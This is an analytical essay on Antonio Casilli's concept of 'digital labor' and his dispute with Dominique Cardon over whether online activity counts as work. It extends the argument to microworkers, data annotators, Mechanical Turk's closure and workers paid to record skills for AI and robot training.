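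Vercellone replies that people have often worked without anyone, themselves included, calling it work. Hunter-gatherers in the Americas did not separate work from the rest of life. It suited European colonists not to tell the hunter-gatherers that Europeans had a word for it, because this let the colonists declare common land ownerless and take it. Like Casilli, he points to housework, which many of the women doing it did not regard as work. Unpaid interns and charity volunteers have a similar problem today.

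These examples show that common sense is a poor judge, but they give weaker support for counting web searches as work. A woman who washes the dishes knows she is washing dishes, and she wants them clean. A person who looks up a recipe wants the recipe. The record of the search, which is what Google can use, is a by-product the person may never think about.

Vercellone tries to deal with this using Marx's distinction between two sides of capitalist production. On one side, people use their intelligence and tools to make something useful. On the other, a firm organizes that activity to make a profit. A worker may be aware of only one side. Charlie Chaplin's character on the assembly line in *Modern Times* sees only mechanical effort for someone else's purposes. Internet users, in contrast, know that they are looking for a recipe or organizing a meeting, but do not notice that a firm is making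 money from it. Vercellone concludes that their activity is conscious and purposeful after all, and that they are unaware only of where the profit goes.

This explains well why users might not feel exploited. As a definition of work it is too broad, because nearly everything people do on purpose is useful to them in some way, including cooking for friends and playing chess. A search then counts as labor only because a company profits from it, which is also the problem with Casilli's definition. The definition also leaves out a phone that synchronizes in its owner's pocket, because nobody is doing anything on purpose.

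Rudolf-Cibien and Pencolé (2024), in *What Should a Good Concept of Labour Do?*, propose that scholars ask openly what functions the concept of labor should serve. Asking this would help in the debate between Casilli and Cardon. A definition broad enough to cover people looking up recipes is of no use to a judge deciding whether a courier gets sick pay, but it might be useful to an official looking for untaxed value.

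### Is the free service a wage?

The Nobel-winning economist Jean Tirole thinks that the services users get for their data count as payment. In the passage that Vercellone discusses, Tirole says that people in effect exchange their data for search engines, social networks, messaging and online video.

Vercellone answers that search engines and social networks are the company's means of production. A factory gives its workers machine tools, but the use of a lathe is not fair pay for operating it. He fits the business into Marx's circuit of capital, A–M–P–M′–A′, where *A* stands for money (*argent*) and *M* for commodities (*marchandises*). The company spends money (*A*) on programmers, servers and free services that attract users (*M*). In production (*P*), paid staff and unpaid users turn those users into targets for advertising (*M′*). Advertisers then pay more for access to the targets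 than the company spent (*A′*). Tirole treats users and advertisers as buyers and sellers who meet on a platform. Vercellone objects that users did not come to buy what the advertisers are selling, and many of them install software to block the advertisements.

The last point is good, but the lathe is a poor comparison. A lathe makes parts for the employer's customers, and the operator has no other use for it, whereas a search engine gives its users the answers they want. People would keep using it if Google stopped collecting data. So Tirole is right to count the service as a real benefit.

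Even if Cardon showed that the service is payment in kind, he would not have refuted Casilli, because in Marx's theory wage earners are exploited although they are paid. Such payment would make the rate of exploitation finite, rather than infinite as Fuchs concludes, but it would not make it zero. To go further, one would have to compare the value of the service with the value of the data. PJ Rey claims that users give more than they get. Vercellone calls this comparison a theoretical mistake, arguing that the tools a firm provides are not wages, but it seems to be the comparison that matters for judging whether the bargain is fair.

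### Cardon on couriers and microworkers

By 2019 Cardon was distinguishing between activities that Casilli had grouped together. In *Culture numérique*, as Cavallari summarizes it, Cardon accepts that everyday actions on platforms produce value and improve the service, but he reports the claim that ordinary users are exploited as other people's thesis. He writes differently about two groups who depend on platforms for money: microworkers, who are often socially isolated and work from home, and drivers and couriers whom companies treat as self-employed although they work much like employees.

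Cardon takes Deliveroo as his example and rejects its description of itself as a neutral go-between for restaurants and their customers. The French labor inspectorate regarded the arrangement as concealed employment because the couriers plainly depended on the company economically and technically. Cardon argues that platforms govern the markets they create. They check the quality of what people sell, collect information on who is reliable and settle disputes between buyers and sellers. He concludes that it is "plus que temps" (high time) to invent regulation that protects people who live from activities that platforms "encadrent et commandent" (supervise and command).

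So Cardon is willing to use the language of the workplace when someone earns a living under a company's orders. This criterion is close to the subordination test that French courts apply. It excludes someone who posts a photograph, because nobody orders them to do it and they don't earn a living from it. Casilli can support the same protection for couriers under his broader definition. On microworkers, Cardon's textbook refers readers to Casilli's *En attendant les robots* (2019). According to La Vie des idées (2019), the central part of that book continues the argument with Cardon over whether "digital labor" is a useful concept.

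## How did the argument carry over into Casilli's account of AI?

*En attendant les robots* ("Waiting for robots") is nearly four times as long as the 2015 book and is mainly about automation, a side issue in the debate with Cardon. Reviewers trace only part of it to that debate. Martin Gibert, who reviewed it for La Vie des idées, links only the central chapters to the debate. Samuel Lamoureux, a communication scholar who reviewed the English edition, adds that Casilli returns throughout to the 2015 question of whether online activity is coerced or disinterested. Neither reviewer credits Cardon with the thesis about AI. Casilli had presented much of that thesis at a conference in September 2016, and the published version, *La plateformisation comme mise au travail des usagers* (Casilli, 2018), cites the 2015 book only as background.

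### From exploitation to subordination

Casilli made his first big revision in an interview, *De la firme à la plateforme* (Vörös and Casilli, 2017). He kept his tests of value, contract and measurement and added a fourth, based on the constant flow of instructions that platforms send users, such as "click here" or "accept this ride". He asked whether a LinkedIn email telling people to log in was any different from an old-fashioned boss's order. He also said he was not particularly attached to the word "exploitation", because people confuse it with alienation, and found "subordination" more useful.

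This makes Casilli's theory harder to defend against Cardon. Users can be exploited even when they post voluntarily, but calling them subordinated implies that they obey, and Cardon's account of why people post counts directly against that claim.

Casilli draws support from labor law in Spain, Germany and Italy, which recognizes a status between employment and self-employment for people who are legally independent but depend economically on a client. He calls this "parasubordination" and argues that platform users are in a technical version of it, with notifications in place of orders. But the usual reason for protecting these workers is that they need the client's money. An Uber driver who keeps refusing rides loses income, while someone who ignores LinkedIn's email loses very little. The French test of subordination also includes sanctions, and users face none for ignoring most notifications.

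Casilli is more convincing about how companies direct people they do not employ. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because buying everything on the market, including each small piece of work, is costly and risky. Employees take orders, and in return the firm protects them from the market's ups and downs. Casilli describes platforms as a cross between a firm and a market. Amazon, for example, has a hierarchy of its own staff and also runs a marketplace where other people trade. A platform can therefore leave workers outside the company, exposed to the market, while its software assigns and measures what they do. This describes a driver's position well, but a person posting holiday photographs bears no market risk.

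### People behind the machines

In a review titled *En attendant les robots*, Besson (2021) retells the opening story of the 2019 book. An intern joins a company that tells its clients an AI does the work, and soon finds that people in Madagascar are doing most of it by hand.

Casilli builds a general argument on cases like this. Automating a job rarely removes all the work in it. Cash machines, for example, took over part of the bank teller's job and left customers to do the rest. Companies split the remaining work into small standard tasks, which Casilli calls taskification, and record the results as data, which he calls datafication. Platforms then pass the tasks to people outside the company for little or no pay. Companies use some of the data to train software that they sell as automatic. Casilli concludes that automation changes human work more than it destroys it, and that the people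 who do the changed work are mostly out of sight.

The book divides digital labor into three forms: on-demand labor, such as driving for Uber or delivering meals; microwork; and "networked social labor", the unpaid work people do on social media. In the 2017 interview, Casilli had also listed connected devices, such as Google's Nest products, as a separate category.

All three forms clearly involve producing data. Casilli says platforms take three kinds of value from it, and a single Uber ride can supply them all. The passenger's rating helps sort good drivers from bad (qualification), Uber takes a commission (monetization), and the record of the trip can help train its software (automation). Casilli says the three forms also share a relationship of subordination, surveillance and unequal rights between workers and the owners of digital services. As with the notifications, this fits drivers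 much better than Facebook users.

Testing the claim that automation moves more work than it removes requires figures, because a bank's customers may spend far less time at cash machines than tellers once spent serving them. Casilli cites American statistics from 2017 showing average productivity gains of less than 1 percent. Besson objects that these figures cover the whole economy, while the book is about platforms. He also thinks Casilli neglects how ordinary companies, such as car makers, reorganize work around software, and that this may be the larger part of the change. Slow productivity growth in 2017 is also weak evidence about the AI of later years.

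### Is a free click like a paid one?

Casilli takes up the dispute with Cardon most directly in the fifth chapter, on social media. He sets a "hedonist" view, in which people take part for free and for pleasure, against his own view of their activity as labor. He points out that amateurs and professionals often do similar things, as when an ordinary user reports violent posts and a paid moderator removes them. He also denies that social media is all pleasure, citing field studies in which young people from working-class families describe the "drudgery" of going on Facebook to control what others reveal about them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks work must be unpleasant and Facebook is fun, but a weaker reply to Cardon, because these young people are protecting their own reputations and nobody has set them a task.

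Gibert finds the argument from click farms the most decisive. Click farms pay people, often in poor countries, to like and share pages on order. Casilli argues that if liking a page is work for them, it must also be work for everyone else. Fake clicks on Facebook reportedly brought in $200 million in 2013. In the 2018 chapter, Casilli explains the demand for click farms. Between October 2013 and February 2014, Facebook cut the share of people who saw a typical post from 12 percent to 6.2 percent and offered to sell the lost visibility back. Companies wanted more clicks than their posts attracted on their own.

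I think the analogy fails because the same act can be work for one person and not for another. In the nineteenth century, Parisian theaters hired people to applaud. Those people were working, but the rest of the audience was not, even though its applause sounded the same and was worth more because it was sincere. Similarly, a fake "like" is valuable only while it passes for a real one. Even the price of a "like" is uncertain, since the estimates Casilli collects range from $0.0005 to $174.

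The English edition has a better example in Twitter, which cut its staff from 7,500 to 1,000 after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and left much of the checking of posts to its users. Lamoureux reports that Casilli treats this as a case of taskification. Volunteers now knowingly do a job that the company once paid for. This supports counting some unpaid activity on social media as work, but it doesn't cover most users, who scroll past posts without checking them.

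Casilli answers the objection from autonomy by placing digital labor in a gray area between salaried employment and *marchandage*. *Marchandage* was an old form of subcontracting in which a middleman took on a job for a fixed price and hired workers to do it for less. The comparison works for couriers, who can choose their hours and still be under a company's control, as Cardon already accepts. But both ends of the gray area are paid work, so it is hard to see how someone who is never paid, and has promised nothing, could be between them.

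The sociologist Dominique Méda, who wrote the book's afterword, proposes control instead of subordination as the test of an employment contract. According to Pallez (2019), in *Le digital labor*, Méda sees a single tie to an employer being replaced by many dependencies without limits of time or place. Her proposal would help couriers who get their instructions from an app, without requiring a ruling on whether Facebook users are working.

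Casilli's preferred remedy also avoids that ruling. In the 2018 chapter he gives details of the basic income that he had only mentioned in 2015. Every citizen would receive it on top of existing benefits, at a level that reflected the local cost of living. Taxes on platforms would fund it, with a higher effective rate for those that depended most on their users. In a June 2025 radio interview, which Casilli (2025) posted as *Data extractivism*, he was still discussing a "digital universal income" as a way to recognize both data workers and ordinary users.

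### A good deal for users?

Gibert, who otherwise admires the book, says that Casilli overlooks the value of the free service. Tirole makes a similar point, but Gibert goes further and calls the exchange a good deal for users, even though they give up their data. In the 2017 interview, Casilli had already dismissed a related argument, "how can I be exploited if I love my work?", as fallacious, because platforms exploit people in the technical sense, as one exploits data. He was responding to a claim about users' happiness, so his reply does not answer Gibert's objection that they get a good deal.

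Besson criticizes the concept itself. He finds the distinction between on-demand and networked social labor far from clear, and says that accumulating examples does not amount to a general theory. Estimates of the number of digital laborers depend heavily on the definition, and Besson reports that the book's figures range from 40 million to several hundred million worldwide.

### Microworkers in France

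Casilli's research group DiPLab (Digital Platform Labor) has studied the paid end of this range. Clément Le Ludec, a sociologist interviewed by Saliou (2026), joined Casilli and Paola Tubaro on the project in 2018. For a year and a half, they investigated whether microworkers in France did the tasks for a little extra money or needed the work to live. Many people in the sample were on the RSA, France's minimum income benefit. Le Ludec says that for someone in that position, even €50 a month from clicking is more than a supplement.

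This is evidence against the idea that microwork is a hobby. It does not show how common such need is among all French microworkers, whose number Casilli gives as 260,000 in his book. It also cannot show that unpaid users are working, because the researchers studied people who did tasks for money. If anything, the finding is a reason to treat the two groups separately, since a person who needs the €50 has to accept bad terms that a Facebook user can refuse. Cardon makes much the same distinction when he singles out people who live from platforms.

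Le Ludec went on to study data annotators in Madagascar, who label the material French AI companies use, and published a book about them in October 2026. His research suggests that the intern's story at the start of *En attendant les robots* was not an isolated case.

### The unnoticed part of every job

Casilli has since tried to describe hidden work more precisely. In *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, 2025), he borrows the phrase "inconspicuous production" from the legal scholar Jethro Lieberman, who coined it in 1970 as a counterpart to Thorstein Veblen's "conspicuous consumption". A lawyer's appearance in court is conspicuous, while putting evidence in a file is not. Casilli uses "invisible work" for whole occupations that society undervalues, such as housework, whereas inconspicuous production is part of every job. An Uber Eats courier,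 for example, visibly delivers meals but also has to repair the bike and message customers.

The idea is useful for deciding what a courier's pay should cover. It is less useful in the dispute with Cardon. The courier's repairs count as work because they are part of a job that everyone recognizes, but chatting on Instagram is not part of any such job. When Casilli extends the concept to "all human activities", he assumes what Cardon disputes.

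Casilli also uses the argument against forecasts of mass unemployment. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk from automation. Ten years later, researchers from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that language models would affect about 80 percent of American workers to some extent, and 19 percent more heavily. Both teams divided jobs into tasks and assessed which ones software could do. Casilli objects that they counted only the tasks that are easy to see, so they made whole jobs look easier to replace than they are. This is a reasonable criticism of the first forecast but a weaker one of the second, because workers affected by language models may well keep their jobs.

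### How well does the thesis fit AI now?

The expanded English edition, *Waiting for Robots*, appeared in January 2025 with new material on generative AI, the pandemic and workers' movements, according to Télécom Paris, where Casilli teaches. By then, AI had changed in a way Gibert had anticipated in 2020, when he asked what would become of Casilli's model if machines no longer needed labeled data. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, do most of their initial learning by predicting the next word in huge quantities of text that nobody has to label.

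Casilli replies that these models still need three kinds of microwork: people prepare training material, check what the models produce, and sometimes imitate an AI by doing its job. Lamoureux gives the example of shoplifting detection, where people may be watching the security cameras while customers believe software is doing it. Casilli is right about the first two kinds. Human examples and judgments are still important in training, although software can check many answers in programming and mathematics. Imitation matters less as models become able to do the work themselves.

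The unlabeled text seems to strengthen his older claim about unpaid users, since it includes an enormous number of posts and comments. When Casilli announced the English edition on his website, he wrote about AI companies extracting value from "every human on Earth". But the text also includes old novels, whose authors accepted no terms of use and had no followers to count. They meet only the value test, and if that were enough, novelists who died long before the internet would count as doing digital labor.

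Casilli's claims about the limits of automation have held up worst. In 2019 he called truly autonomous AI a "logical impossibility", arguing that human intelligence keeps changing and only humans can keep its artificial copy up to date. In the 2025 chapter he says more cautiously that complete automation "may be an unattainable goal". The 2019 argument was never strong. Lawyers have to keep reading new judgments, yet they can work independently. A model can also look up recent information without anyone labeling it first.

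Casilli also argues that less formal tasks are harder to automate. He says a model will handle the natural logarithm of π better than the question of how many feet fit in a shoe. He took the shoe question from a 2020 article on GPT-3, and current models answer both easily. Lieberman expected machines to take over the routine, unnoticed part of work, and he looks more right than Casilli on this point.

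In August 2026 Amazon announced that it would close Mechanical Turk, Casilli's main example of microwork since 2015, on September 30. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* links the decision to AI's effect on the kind of work people did there, such as tagging images and transcribing. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), who relied on the site as a full-time job after falling ill in 2015, rejects the idea that workers simply chose low pay and says she had no meaningful choice. Her account supports Casilli's point about dependence, but the closure suggests, against his view, that this kind of hidden work can shrink.

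*Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them in Venezuela, where people turned to the work during the country's economic collapse. These interviews are too few to show how large the workforce is, but they show that AI companies' suppliers still find labor where people have few alternatives. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) describes gig-style terms also spreading to doctors and lawyers.

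Companies are also paying people to record physical skills. *Employés… à se remplacer* (Guillaud, 2026) describes Dre Wooden, a hairdresser near Dallas who wears a vest with five cameras while cutting hair. Clients pay for the haircut, and a technology company pays for the recording, which will help train robots. The platform Shift reportedly pays more than 35,000 people in about fifteen countries for such recordings. This fits Casilli's account of training well, because the companies need know-how that nobody has written down. Making the recordings is also work by Cardon's standards, because a company requests and pays for them.

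Virginia Gutierrez, a nail technician who records her work in the same way, says the pay is above the minimum wage but far below what the data is worth to the company. She expects that once companies have captured the skills of her trade, they will no longer need the people who taught them. Instawork, which supplies recording equipment to workers like her, answers that robots will still need human supervision and maintenance. Casilli would agree, but the robots may need far fewer people than they replace, and those people might not be nail technicians.
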